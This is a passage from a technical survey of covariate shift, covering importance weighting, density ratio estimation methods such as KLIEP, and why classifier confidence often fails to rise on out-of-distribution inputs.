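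Excluding noise, the flat line has a mean squared error of 2 on the training inputs and 7 on the test inputs, while y = 2x has an error of 7 on the training inputs and 2 on the test inputs. Weighting therefore worsens the fit on the training inputs to improve it on the test inputs.

An analyst who fits a parabola, a + bx + cx², faces no such trade-off. The model family contains the true curve, so the weighted and unweighted fits both converge to y = x².

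Shimodaira proved results of this kind for maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters θ that make the observed labels most probable. The measure of success is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (how far one distribution is from another) between the true and predicted label distributions, averaged over the test inputs. The density ratio w(x) is the best weight function in large samples when the model is misspecified, while equal weights are best when it is correct.

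Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short argument for why a correct model doesn't need the weights. If θ* is the true parameter, then at every single x

$$\mathbb{E}_{y|x}\bigl[\log p_{\theta^*}(y|x) - \log p_\theta(y|x)\bigr] \geq 0$$

because the left side is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. No other parameter beats θ* at any input, so θ* is also the best choice for any mix of inputs. Weights can't improve what the estimate converges to. They only affect how much it varies from sample to sample.

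### The price of weighting

Uneven weights make a sample behave like a smaller one. Suppose n labels each have variance σ². Their plain average has variance σ²/n, while their weighted average has variance σ²Σw²/(Σw)². The weighted average is therefore only as precise as a plain average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum w)^2}{\sum w^2} \approx \frac{n}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2]}$$

labels, which is called the effective sample size. The approximation uses the fact that the weights average 1.

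Take two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at 0 in training and at m in the test data. The ratio of their densities is w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2), and so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w^2] = e^{-m^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[e^{2mx}] = e^{-m^2}e^{2m^2} = e^{m^2}$$

The effective sample size is about n/exp(m²). With 10,000 training examples, that is 3,679 when m = 1, 183 when m = 2 and about 1 when m = 3. Even if both Gaussians have the same centre, the average of w² is infinite when the test variance is at least twice the training variance.

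The same factor applies to a fitted line. If the labels follow a straight line with noise variance σ², then in large samples the extra squared error on the test inputs is about (2 + m²)σ²/n without weights and exp(m²) times that with weights. For m = 2, an analyst who weights a correct model needs about 55 times as much data to match the unweighted fit.

An analyst may also miss the problem. When m = 2, half of the average of w² comes from inputs above 4, but the training density there is so low that a sample of 10,000 training inputs usually contains none of them. The effective sample size computed from that sample's weights will then usually be higher than 183.

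Shifts in several independent inputs add up, because m² becomes the sum of the squared shifts. If 20 inputs each move by half a standard deviation, m² is 5 and 10,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 67, even if none of the 20 inputs is related to the label. Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) also note in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* that a shift in an irrelevant input changes the weights and can add variance without changing the prediction problem.

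### Partial weights and weighted cross-validation

A compromise between equal weights and full weights is to use w(x)^λ for some λ between 0 and 1. In the Gaussian example, this is equivalent to weighting for test inputs centred at λm instead of m, and it raises the effective sample size to n/exp(λ²m²). For the line fitted to y = x² with m = 1, full weights reduce the test error from 7 to 2 but leave an effective sample size of 37% of n. With λ = 0.5, the fitted line is y = x + 0.75. This removes most of the avoidable error, leaving a test error of about 3.1, and the effective sample size is 78% of n.

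The best λ depends on the sample size, the noise and how wrong the model is, so the analyst has to choose it from data. Shimodaira chose it with an information criterion, a formula that estimates the expected loss. Cross-validation, a more general tool, fits the model on part of the training data and measures its loss on the rest. Under covariate shift, ordinary cross-validation estimates the loss on inputs distributed like the training data instead of the test data. For the flat line y = 1, it would estimate an error of about 2 plus noise, but the error on the test inputs is 7 plus noise.

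Sugiyama and colleagues correct this by weighting each held-out loss. In the version that leaves out one example at a time, the estimate is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(x_j)\,\ell\bigl(y_j, \hat f_{-j}(x_j)\bigr)$$

where f̂₋ⱼ is the model fitted without example j. Since f̂₋ⱼ doesn't depend on example j, we can treat it as fixed and apply the weighting identity to that example alone. The expected value of the estimate is then exactly the expected test loss of a model trained on n − 1 examples. The proof assumes nothing about the loss, the model or the fitting method, so it also covers a classifier's error rate. It does assume that the weights are known and finite.

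In one experiment, Sugiyama and colleagues fitted a straight line to 150 noisy points from the sinc function, a wave that dies away on both sides of a central peak. The training inputs were centred at 1 and the test inputs at 2, where training points were scarce. They chose λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. The average test error was 0.356 when they used ordinary cross-validation to choose λ, 0.077 with weighted cross-validation, and 0.069 with the best λ in each repetition. Label noise alone contributes 0.0625, so weighted cross-validation came close to the best possible result. But this is a favourable case, with one input variable, a badly misspecified model and known densities.

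### Estimating the ratio

In practice, the analyst doesn't know w(x) and has to estimate it from unlabelled training and test inputs. Estimating the test and training densities separately and dividing the first by the second works poorly when x has many dimensions, because density estimation is then hard and the division magnifies errors wherever the estimated training density is small.

Kernel mean matching, a method by Huang and colleagues, weights the training inputs without estimating densities. It picks the weights so that the weighted average of the training inputs' features matches the average of the test inputs' features. The features come from a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and can capture much more than the inputs' means. If fever is the clinic's only feature, the match requires the weights 2 and 0.65 from the start of this section.

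Kernel mean matching depends heavily on the width of the kernel, meaning how close two inputs must be to count as similar. It also produces weights only at the training inputs, so the analyst can't check them on held-out data. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, solve this with the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP). They model the ratio as a sum of Gaussian bumps centred on test inputs, with heights α that can't be negative:

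$$\hat w(x) = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - c_\ell\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Multiplying this by the training density gives an estimate of the test density. KLIEP chooses the heights that minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true test density to the estimate. After dropping a term that doesn't depend on α, this becomes

$$\text{maximize}\;\; \frac{1}{n_{\text{test}}}\sum_j \log \hat w(x_j^{\text{test}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{n_{\text{train}}}\sum_i \hat w(x_i^{\text{train}}) = 1$$

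The objective increases when the weights are high where test inputs lie, and the constraint stops the weights from being high everywhere. In the clinic, with weight a for fever and b for no fever, the problem is to maximize 0.52 log a + 0.48 log b subject to 0.26a + 0.74b = 1. The solution is again a = 2 and b = 0.65. The analyst can choose the bump width σ without labels, by holding out some test inputs and picking the width with the highest average log weight on them.

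Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues compared the methods on nine benchmark datasets in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*. They used 100 training examples for each dataset and picked test examples so that large values of one input were more common than in training. The table shows the average test error over the nine datasets, relative to no weighting. The logistic regression method trains a classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs and converts its probabilities into weights.

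| Method | Relative test error |
|---|---|
| No weights | 1.00 |
| KLIEP | 0.94 |
| Kernel mean matching, three kernel widths | 0.98, 1.00 and 1.20 |
| Logistic regression | 1.06 |
| Two separate density estimates | 1.07 |

KLIEP had a lower average error than no weighting on all nine datasets, but the overall gain was only 6%. Weights computed from separate density estimates gave a higher error than no weighting on seven of them.

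Even KLIEP's weights can make predictions worse in small samples. Zhang and colleagues used them to predict the birth weights of American babies born in 2024 from records of births in 2016. They fitted linear models to between 50 and 200 records and measured how far each method's squared error exceeded that of the best method in each repetition. Full weighting did worse than no weighting at every sample size, though the difference was only about 0.003 squared kilograms even at 50 records. Their own method, which averages the models fitted with different values of λ, did best. In their simulations, unweighted models did well with small samples and noisy labels. Stronger weighting became more competitive as the noise fell, because the error from fitting the wrong kind of model then mattered more than the variance.

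Large weights are also a problem for theory, since many proofs assume w(x) has an upper limit. The ratio for two shifted Gaussians, exp(mx − m²/2), has no upper limit. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) develops estimates for such cases.

To limit the effect of irrelevant inputs, Jiao and colleagues first train a network to compress the inputs into a few features that predict the label, and then estimate the density ratio of those features only. If the compression keeps everything relevant to the label, their upper bound on the extra loss shrinks like n^(−β/(2β+d)) instead of n^(−β/(2β+p)), where p is the number of inputs, d is the number of features and β measures how smooth the functions are. With β = 2, halving the bound takes about 23 times as much data for 5 features, but 2⁵² times as much for 100 raw inputs. These are worst-case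 bounds, so real problems may be much easier. In experiments on six datasets, the method had the highest average accuracy of four variants. But the compression has to meet Tasche's sufficiency condition, and one learned only from the training distribution may not.

### Whether a good enough model needs weights

Storkey (2009) pointed out that a modeller who has the true p(y|x) has nothing to correct. Predictions depend only on p(y|x), which covariate shift by definition does not change. This suggests that the remedy for covariate shift is a better model, and that weighting only adapts a bad model to one set of test inputs.

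Sugiyama and colleagues answered a version of this criticism in 2008. They accept that a complex enough model removes the need for weights in large samples, but its estimates vary a lot when data are limited. Analysts therefore need a model that is "complex enough but not too complex", which they usually choose by cross-validation. Cross-validation is biased under covariate shift unless it is weighted. On this view, choosing a model requires weights even if fitting the chosen model doesn't.

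Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, strengthened the case against weighting. Shimodaira had shown that equal weights are the best weights for a correct model, which left open whether some entirely different method could do better. Ge and colleagues prove that none can, up to a constant factor, once the sample is large enough. The extra loss of unweighted maximum likelihood on the test inputs is of order

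$$\frac{\text{Tr}(I_{\text{test}}\,I_{\text{train}}^{-1})}{n}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here I is the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how precisely labels at typical inputs determine each parameter. The ratio is large if predictions on the test inputs depend on parameters that the training inputs reveal little about. For linear regression with d inputs, when the training Gaussian has variance 1 in every direction and the test Gaussian has the same variance but a centre shifted by a distance m, the trace is m² + d. The error therefore grows with the square of the shift, whereas the cost of weighting grows like exp(m²). The theorem also needs no upper limit on w(x).

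Ge and colleagues show that when the model is misspecified, unweighted maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer, while the weighted version converges to the right one. They also prove that weighting is optimal in some specially constructed cases. Their analysis of weighting requires an upper limit on w(x).

Ge and colleagues argue that their result for correct models matters more and more in practice, because large modern models can represent almost any relation between inputs and labels. But the theorem doesn't cover a neural network with more parameters than training examples, because it assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that the sample is large compared with the number of parameters, d. For logistic regression, the required sample grows like d⁴ even without shift, though Ge and colleagues say this bound may not be tight.

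Very flexible models can be misspecified too. For instance, a family of smooth functions can't represent a jump. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, study kernel ridge regression, which ranges from simple linear models to highly flexible ones depending on the kernel. They prove that it converges to the model family's best approximation of the true function, and that the weights determine which inputs that approximation is best for, as with the straight line and the curve. As the family gets richer, the best approximations for different inputs become more alike, so the weights matter less. Gogolashvili and colleagues use this to explain why larger models seem to cope better with covariate shift.

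### Weights in deep networks

Deep networks raise another difficulty, because weights may not affect what they learn. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on CIFAR-10 and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of this effect had gone. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Among models with the same weights but different random starting points, the figure was 78%. (The comparison is not quite like for like, because each differently weighted "model" was a majority vote of nine networks.)

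A straight line can't fit a curve everywhere, and the weights on the training examples determine where it makes its errors, but a network that labels every training image correctly has no errors to move. Consistent with this explanation, Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularization, a penalty on large parameters, restored some of the effect of weighting, since it can stop a network from fitting the data so closely. Stopping training early also preserved the effect. When they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognize paraphrases, the most strongly weighted versions took over 100 passes through the data to settle, whereas practitioners usually stop after three or four.

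Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes, as one would for label shift, so their experiments don't test covariate shift directly. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove a result for weights on individual examples, which includes the weights for covariate shift. For example, suppose a linear model has three parameters, all starting at zero, and is trained on two inputs, (1, 0, 0) with label 2 and (0, 1, 0) with label 5. Gradient descent ends at the parameters (2, 5, 0) whatever the weights. A higher weight on the second example only makes the second parameter reach 5 sooner, and no weight changes the third parameter, because both inputs have a zero in that position.

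Each step of gradient descent adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the training inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters reachable by such steps fits all the labels, so every weighting that fits them leads to the same parameters. Zhai and colleagues extend this to very wide networks trained with squared loss, where the difference between the weighted and unweighted predictions vanishes as width grows. They also show that regularization helps only if it is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) also gives a theoretical account of the fading effect. Gogolashvili and colleagues note that this work suggests some benefits of weighting too.

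Direct evidence on covariate shift in deep networks is more limited than these results might suggest. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) reproduced Byrd and Lipton's main finding and then tested an actual covariate shift. The task was to tell animals from vehicles when the ratios of cats to dogs and of cars to trucks differed between training and test. Vo reports negligible gains from weighting, but all the models, including one trained without any shift, had a validation accuracy of about 50.3%. That is close to chance for two classes, so the experiment can't show whether weighting helps.

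### The assumption enters AI safety

The dispute over weighting reached AI safety through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed robustness to distributional change as one of five practical research problems. They worried that a system could perform badly on unfamiliar inputs while remaining confident. Some of them had trained speech recognizers on clean recordings and seen them make confident mistakes on noisy ones.

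Amodei and colleagues describe both of the approaches covered above. The first assumes covariate shift and reweights the training data, but the variance is very large or even infinite unless the training and test distributions are close. The second assumes a well-specified model family, in which a single model is best for both distributions, though real models are often misspecified. They suggest that highly expressive models such as neural networks might overcome this misspecification, and Ge and colleagues hope so too.

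Both approaches rely on p(y|x) staying the same. Amodei and colleagues call this assumption very strong and untestable, and they worry that it could lead a system to fail silently. The assumption could be tested with labelled test data, but the point of weighting is to do without them. For example, when the clinic's disease became twice as common, reweighting the old records by temperature would have given an estimate of 11.7% sick instead of the correct 20%, with no warning.

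## Why a classifier's uncertainty may not rise on unfamiliar inputs

Reweighting gives no warning when its assumptions fail, but a classifier's own confidence might. The case for treating low confidence as an alarm rests on three premises:

1. Unfamiliar inputs lie where training data are sparse.
2. Where training data are sparse, the classifier's estimate of p(y|x) is unreliable.
3. Where the estimate is unreliable, the classifier's confidence is low.

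Each premise is true of some classifiers and some shifts, but none is true in general.

### Unfamiliar inputs and sparse data

The crowded clinic underwent a covariate shift, but none of its inputs were unfamiliar, since the training data already contained many patients with a fever. The classifier's average confidence falls from 90% to 83% only because feverish patients, who are harder to classify, have become more common. If the clinic had turned feverish patients away instead, the average would have risen.

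Inputs from a new class can also fall where training data are plentiful. Most patients with the new infection had a fever, as many earlier patients did. Because temperature was the only input, the data could not distinguish them from earlier patients with a fever.

### Sparse data and unreliable estimates

Under covariate shift, the best possible classifier remains the best. However, as Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, a learned approximation of it can be arbitrarily bad where training inputs are few or absent.

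Let η(x) be the true probability of label 1 and η̂(x) the learned one. The chance of a wrong prediction at x then satisfies

$$R(x) \le \min\{\eta(x),\,1-\eta(x)\} + 2\,|\hat\eta(x)-\eta(x)|$$

No classifier can avoid the first term, which Kotelevskii and colleagues treat as aleatoric uncertainty. The second term, which they treat as epistemic uncertainty, is an upper bound on the extra error from learning the wrong probability. If η is 0.8 and the classifier has learned 0.4, it predicts label 0 and is wrong 80% of the time, which is 60 percentage points more than necessary and within the bound of 80. Covariate shift leaves R(x) unchanged at every x, so an estimate of R(x) from training data remains valid for test inputs.

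The difficulty is that nobody knows how far η̂ is from η. Kotelevskii and colleagues therefore use an estimator whose errors statisticians understand well, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. It takes the share of training examples that have label 1, and counts examples near x more heavily than distant ones. In large samples its error is roughly Gaussian, with variance

$$\tau^2(x) = \frac{C}{N}\,\frac{\eta(x)\,(1-\eta(x))}{p(x)}$$

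where N is the number of training examples, p(x) is their density and C depends on how quickly the weights fall with distance. A Gaussian error with standard deviation τ has an average size of √(2/π) τ, which gives the uncertainty score

$$U(x) = \min\{\eta(x),\,1-\eta(x)\} + 2\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\tau(x)$$

Suppose there are 1,000 training examples, each with a single input, the weights follow a Gaussian of width 0.1, and η is 0.8. The first term is 0.2 everywhere. The second is 0.05 where the training density is 0.4 and 0.17 where the density is 0.04.

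Kotelevskii and colleagues apply the formula to a trained network's features and use the second term to detect OOD inputs. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and house numbers as the OOD inputs, the second term had an AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.797 for maximum softmax probability and 0.829 for an ensemble of five networks. They also tested a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, on two harder test sets. On one of these, the second term had an AUROC of 0.824, while maximum softmax probability had 0.282, far worse than guessing.

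These results support estimating the density of the training data, but they don't show that the classifier's own confidence falls where that density is low. The formula also accounts only for random variation in the neighbours' labels. If all the neighbours have the same label, the estimate of η(1 − η) is zero, and so is the second term, however far away the neighbours are.

Predictions can also be good where training data are sparse. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, imagine two logistic regressions with a single input variable. One has training data only near the decision boundary, and the other only at extreme values. The first predicts well over the whole range, because extreme inputs are easy to classify once the boundary is known. The second may do badly near the boundary, where it had no data. A score based on distance from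 the training data would rise in both cases.

### Confidence far from the data

Suppose all training inputs lie between −3 and 3, and a logistic regression has learned

$$p(y=1|x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The classifier's confidence in label 1 is 50% at the boundary, x = 0, and 95% at x = 3, the edge of the training data. At x = 10 it is 99.995%, and at x = 20 the probability of the other label is about two in a billion. Each increase of 1 in x divides the odds against label 1 by e, or about 2.7. The formula for confidence uses the distance from the boundary but not the distance from the training data.

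High confidence at x = 20 is correct if the logistic rule still holds there. The training data can't show whether it does.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that many neural networks become more confident as inputs move far from the training data. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function in each. A straight line outwards from the origin eventually enters a final region, where each logit changes at a constant rate. If the three logits at distance α are 0.3α, 0.2α and −0.1α, the confidence is 0.39 at α = 1, 0.72 at α = 10 and 0.99995 at α = 100. Confidence approaches 1 in almost every direction, provided that no two logits have exactly the same linear part.

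Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to calibrate a trained network, only moves the overconfidence further from the training data. Changing the architecture can remove it. In a radial basis function network, the logits are sums of bumps centred on training inputs. Far from the data the bumps approach zero, so the class probabilities approach an even split. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to ReLU networks and proves that this class's probability dominates far from the data.

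Pixel values have upper and lower limits, so the theorem of Hein and colleagues doesn't directly apply to images. For images, they added noise pictures to the training data and penalized confident predictions on them, which also lowered confidence on photographs from unrelated datasets. But when Li and colleagues similarly trained a CIFAR-10 network to be uncertain about a set of unrelated photographs, its accuracy on corrupted and otherwise shifted CIFAR-10 images fell by over 10%.

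### Averaging over many models

A Bayesian classifier keeps many settings of its parameters instead of one. It starts with a prior, a distribution over settings that its designers choose in advance. The training labels turn the prior into a posterior, which favours the settings that predict those labels well. For a new input x*, the classifier averages the predictions of all settings θ:

$$p(y^*|x^*, D) = \int p(y^*|x^*, \theta)\; p(\theta|D)\, d\theta$$

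where D is the training data. One might expect the settings to disagree more about unfamiliar inputs, and the averaged confidence to fall. But as Slavutsky and Blei observe, a new unlabelled input leaves the posterior p(θ|D) unchanged, because it has no label for the settings to predict well or badly. It affects only the predictions being averaged, and these need not spread out evenly.

In the logistic example, suppose the slope w has a Gaussian posterior with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. Averaging the prediction over this posterior gives a confidence of 90% at x = 3, instead of 95%. As x increases further, positive slopes give probabilities near 1 and negative slopes give probabilities near 0, so the average approaches the posterior probability that w is positive, which is 97.7%. Averaging therefore limits the confidence to below 97.7%, but the confidence still rises with distance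 from the data.

Richer models don't necessarily become more uncertain on unfamiliar inputs. In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) studied infinitely wide networks, for which Bayesian averages can be computed exactly. With common architectures, the resulting uncertainty didn't reflect where the training inputs were.

Slavutsky and Blei make the prior depend on the new input. Their main example is a logistic regression with two inputs, one of which never varies in training. Suppose it always equals 1. The score is β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, so the training data determine the sum β₀ + β₂ but can't divide it between the two. Take three settings with the same β₁ that fit the training data equally well, and a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 3:

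| β₀ | β₂ | Score at the new input | Probability of label 1 | Factor p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 27% | 0.20 |

With equal weights, the average probability is 65%. The new prior multiplies each setting's weight by the factor in the last column, where p is the probability that the setting gives to label 1 at the new input. This factor is largest when p is one half, so confident settings lose weight and the average falls to 55%. On a familiar input, all the settings that fit the training data give nearly the same probability, so the factor has little effect on the average.

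In one simulation, Slavutsky and Blei removed the middle of the input range, where the labels are most uncertain, from the training data. Their method had the highest accuracy and the lowest calibration error of the four they compared, and its uncertainty was higher in the gap. They also report higher accuracy on corrupted photographs, but this isn't evidence about uncertainty, and a tenth of their training images were already corrupted.

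### An earlier surprise with Bayesian networks

By 2021, Bayesian neural networks had a good reputation on shifted inputs, based mostly on tests of rough approximations to them. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a very slow method that samples the posterior much more accurately. Accuracy on corrupted images was poor, which suggested that the earlier methods had done well there *because* their approximations were bad.

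*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) explains why Bayesian model averaging can do worse than conventional training on unfamiliar inputs. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian average was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for a single conventionally trained network. On clean images, the Bayesian average was more than 5% better.

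In the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are black in every training image, so their value is always zero. The weights on those pixels never affect a training prediction, so their posterior is the same as their prior. If noise brightens the corners of a test image, the network multiplies those pixels by random weights drawn from the prior. If 100 such pixels take the value 0.5 and the weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the total input to a unit in the next layer changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. The same happens when a test image changes any linear combination of pixels that was constant in training.

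Conventional training penalizes large weights and pushes the unused ones to zero, so the corners don't affect the network's output. The same is true for an ensemble of conventionally trained networks, which explains why ensembles performed better on corrupted inputs.

A dead pixel and the constant input in Slavutsky and Blei's example pose the same problem, because the training data leave a coefficient undetermined in both cases. Doubt is reasonable if the input is a medical measurement that has never varied before, but it needlessly lowers confidence in a good prediction if the input is the corner of a picture of a digit. People can tell these cases apart because they know what the inputs mean, but nothing in the training data distinguishes them.

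Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training inputs barely vary. This improved accuracy on most corruptions, but the Bayesian average still did worse than a single network on images with altered contrast. A later method, ShiftMatch, did better than both this prior and ordinary ensembles in the 2022 paper *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks*.

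### Uncertainty about the label and about the origin

Li and colleagues argue that a classifier's uncertainty is the wrong quantity for OOD detection, because it concerns which of the listed labels is correct, not whether the input came from a different distribution. They trained a network that classified airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. Training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Another network, trained only on automobiles and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

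A classifier can also be uncertain about familiar inputs, as when an ImageNet photograph shows several objects and more than one label fits. Li and colleagues found that confidence-based scores barely separated such photographs from photographs of new classes, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Across 14 networks and three sets of OOD images, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted 66.5% of the OOD ones.

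Li and colleagues tested how much a better score could achieve by training what they call an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from the features of both familiar and OOD images. Real detectors don't have the OOD images to learn from. Even with a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC for new ImageNet classes was below 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, which seems too strong, because a nonlinear oracle might separate the same features better.

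Usable detectors also performed much worse than the oracle. For the Mahalanobis score, much of the gap came from features that were irrelevant to the particular OOD images. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised its AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average, but choosing them required OOD examples, and the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a similar gap on other datasets, but traced one very low AUROC to a benchmark error in which the "OOD" images included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911, so a low score can also result from a flawed test.

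Li and colleagues extend their objection to epistemic uncertainty, arguing that it should vanish as training data accumulate and the posterior narrows to a single parameter setting, even though there are as many possible OOD inputs as before. In their experiment, more training data made detection worse. But a posterior doesn't always narrow. The weights on dead pixels keep their prior however many digits the network trains on, and in Young's counterexample the epistemic uncertainty at the unseen input stays at ln 2.

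Defenders of uncertainty estimates can reply that the estimates were never meant to show where an input came from. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) says that confidence should track error or the probability of being correct, so that a user can decide whether a prediction is useful. It treats OOD detection in a separate chapter. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) rejects OOD detection as a benchmark for its estimates of epistemic uncertainty. People may disagree more about a photograph from the training distribution than about one from outside it.

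This reply works for covariate shift. If a classifier confidently and correctly labels a blurred cat, its confidence is justified, whether or not the blur itself should be flagged. But the reply doesn't justify the confidence of the network that labeled dogs as trucks, because those answers were wrong.

Avoiding errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs call for different uncertainty scores. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) studied classifiers trained on partly mislabelled data and found that the classifiers' low-confidence mistakes on familiar images get much the same scores as out-of-distribution images. A user who wants to avoid errors can reject both groups, but an engineer checking whether a camera has failed needs to tell them apart and can't do so from these scores.

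### The limits of an ensemble

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, also argue that predictive uncertainty can't identify unfamiliar inputs, and they begin with a mathematical limit. An ensemble of M models averages their probabilities with equal weights. For any label, the average p̄(y|x) is at most the largest probability that any model gives, and at least 1/M of it. Taking negative logarithms and averaging over labels gives

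$$L \;\le\; H(\bar p) \;\le\; L + \log M, \qquad L = -\sum_y \bar p(y|x)\,\log \max_m p_m(y|x)$$

For each label, L uses only the model that gives that label the highest probability. The entropy of the ensemble's combined prediction can exceed L by at most ln M, where M is the number of models. If five models are each certain of a different class, L is 0 and the entropy is ln 5, or 1.61. Equal probabilities for ten classes would give an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30, which the five models can't reach unless some of them are uncertain. If all five confidently make the same mistake, the entropy is close to 0.

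Aldomà and colleagues argue that different degrees of shift can produce similar uncertainty because of this limit. But the limit alone doesn't prevent detection. A detector only has to rank inputs, and a score with an upper limit can still rank every OOD input above every familiar one.

Their experiment gives a more direct reason to doubt that uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs. They trained ensembles of five small networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% images of house numbers. House numbers were more common among the high-entropy images, but many CIFAR-10 images also had high entropy. Epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher for the house numbers, and it was less useful than aleatoric uncertainty for deciding which predictions to reject. The two groups were even harder to separate when noisy CIFAR-10 images replaced the house numbers.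 However, the networks were only about 68% accurate, so many ordinary images were bound to look uncertain, and better networks might have produced less overlap.

### Modelling the inputs themselves

Aldomà and colleagues conclude that a system also needs a model of p(x), which estimates how plausible an input is under the training distribution. Multiplying p(x) by the classifier's probabilities gives the joint distribution of inputs and labels, so an implausible input gets a low score even when the classifier is confident about its label. When they used an ideal value of p(x), which no deployed system would have, the combined score was substantially better at selecting predictions to reject.

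p(x) is very hard to estimate for images. A low joint score also doesn't show whether the input was unfamiliar or its label was uncertain.

Density models have a poor record of detecting unfamiliar inputs. As Aldomà and colleagues recount, Nalisnick and colleagues showed that deep generative models can assign higher densities to images from other datasets than to images like their training images. Serrà and colleagues later found that simpler images tend to get higher densities.

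Even a perfect density model has limits. Li and colleagues point out that, by Bayes' rule, the odds that x is out of distribution are proportional to

$$\frac{p(x|\text{OOD})}{p(x)}$$

and a model of the training inputs supplies only the denominator. In their example, familiar inputs follow a Gaussian centred at 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred at 2, both with variance 1. If a detector treats inputs with a low density under the true familiar distribution as unusual, its AUROC is 0.855. If it uses a badly wrong model, a Gaussian centred far to the left, its AUROC is 0.921, the best possible. The wrong model treats large values as unusual, which happens to suit these OOD inputs. If they had been centred at −2, its AUROC would have been 0.079.

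Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in real features. They gradually replaced the covariance matrix of the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score with a cruder one. As they did so, the model fitted familiar ImageNet features increasingly poorly but became steadily better at detecting new classes.

Density also depends on how one describes the inputs. If the side lengths of squares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every length has the same density, but the density over areas is higher for small squares than for large ones. The level of detail also matters. Suppose half of the training photographs show dogs of 1,000 equally common breeds and the other half show cats of 10 equally common breeds. A model of breeds would assign each dog a probability 100 times lower than each cat, although dogs and cats are equally common in the training set.

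In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik defend ratios of two densities as a principled method, which others had seen as a workaround for the failures of single densities. A ratio doesn't change when the inputs are described by area instead of length. If the OOD inputs are the test inputs, the ratio above is the importance weight from the previous section.

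Liu and Ziebart (2017), in *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views*, use the inverse of that weight to control a classifier's confidence directly. They look for the predictions that do best against the least favourable labels consistent with statistics of the training data. For the logarithmic loss, the solution is

$$\hat p(y|x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}\;\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)\right)$$

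where φ(x, y) lists features of the input and label, and θ contains the learned weights. With two classes, log-odds of 4 give a confidence of 98% if an input is equally common in training and test. If it is ten times as common in the test data, the same weights give log-odds of 0.4 and a confidence of 60%.

This method builds the third premise into the classifier by lowering its confidence where training data are relatively sparse. But it requires a sample of test inputs to estimate the ratio. Liu and Ziebart also warn that with many input variables, the method can assign nearly equal probabilities to the classes even where the training data would have supported a better prediction.

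## Measuring accuracy and calibration on shifted inputs

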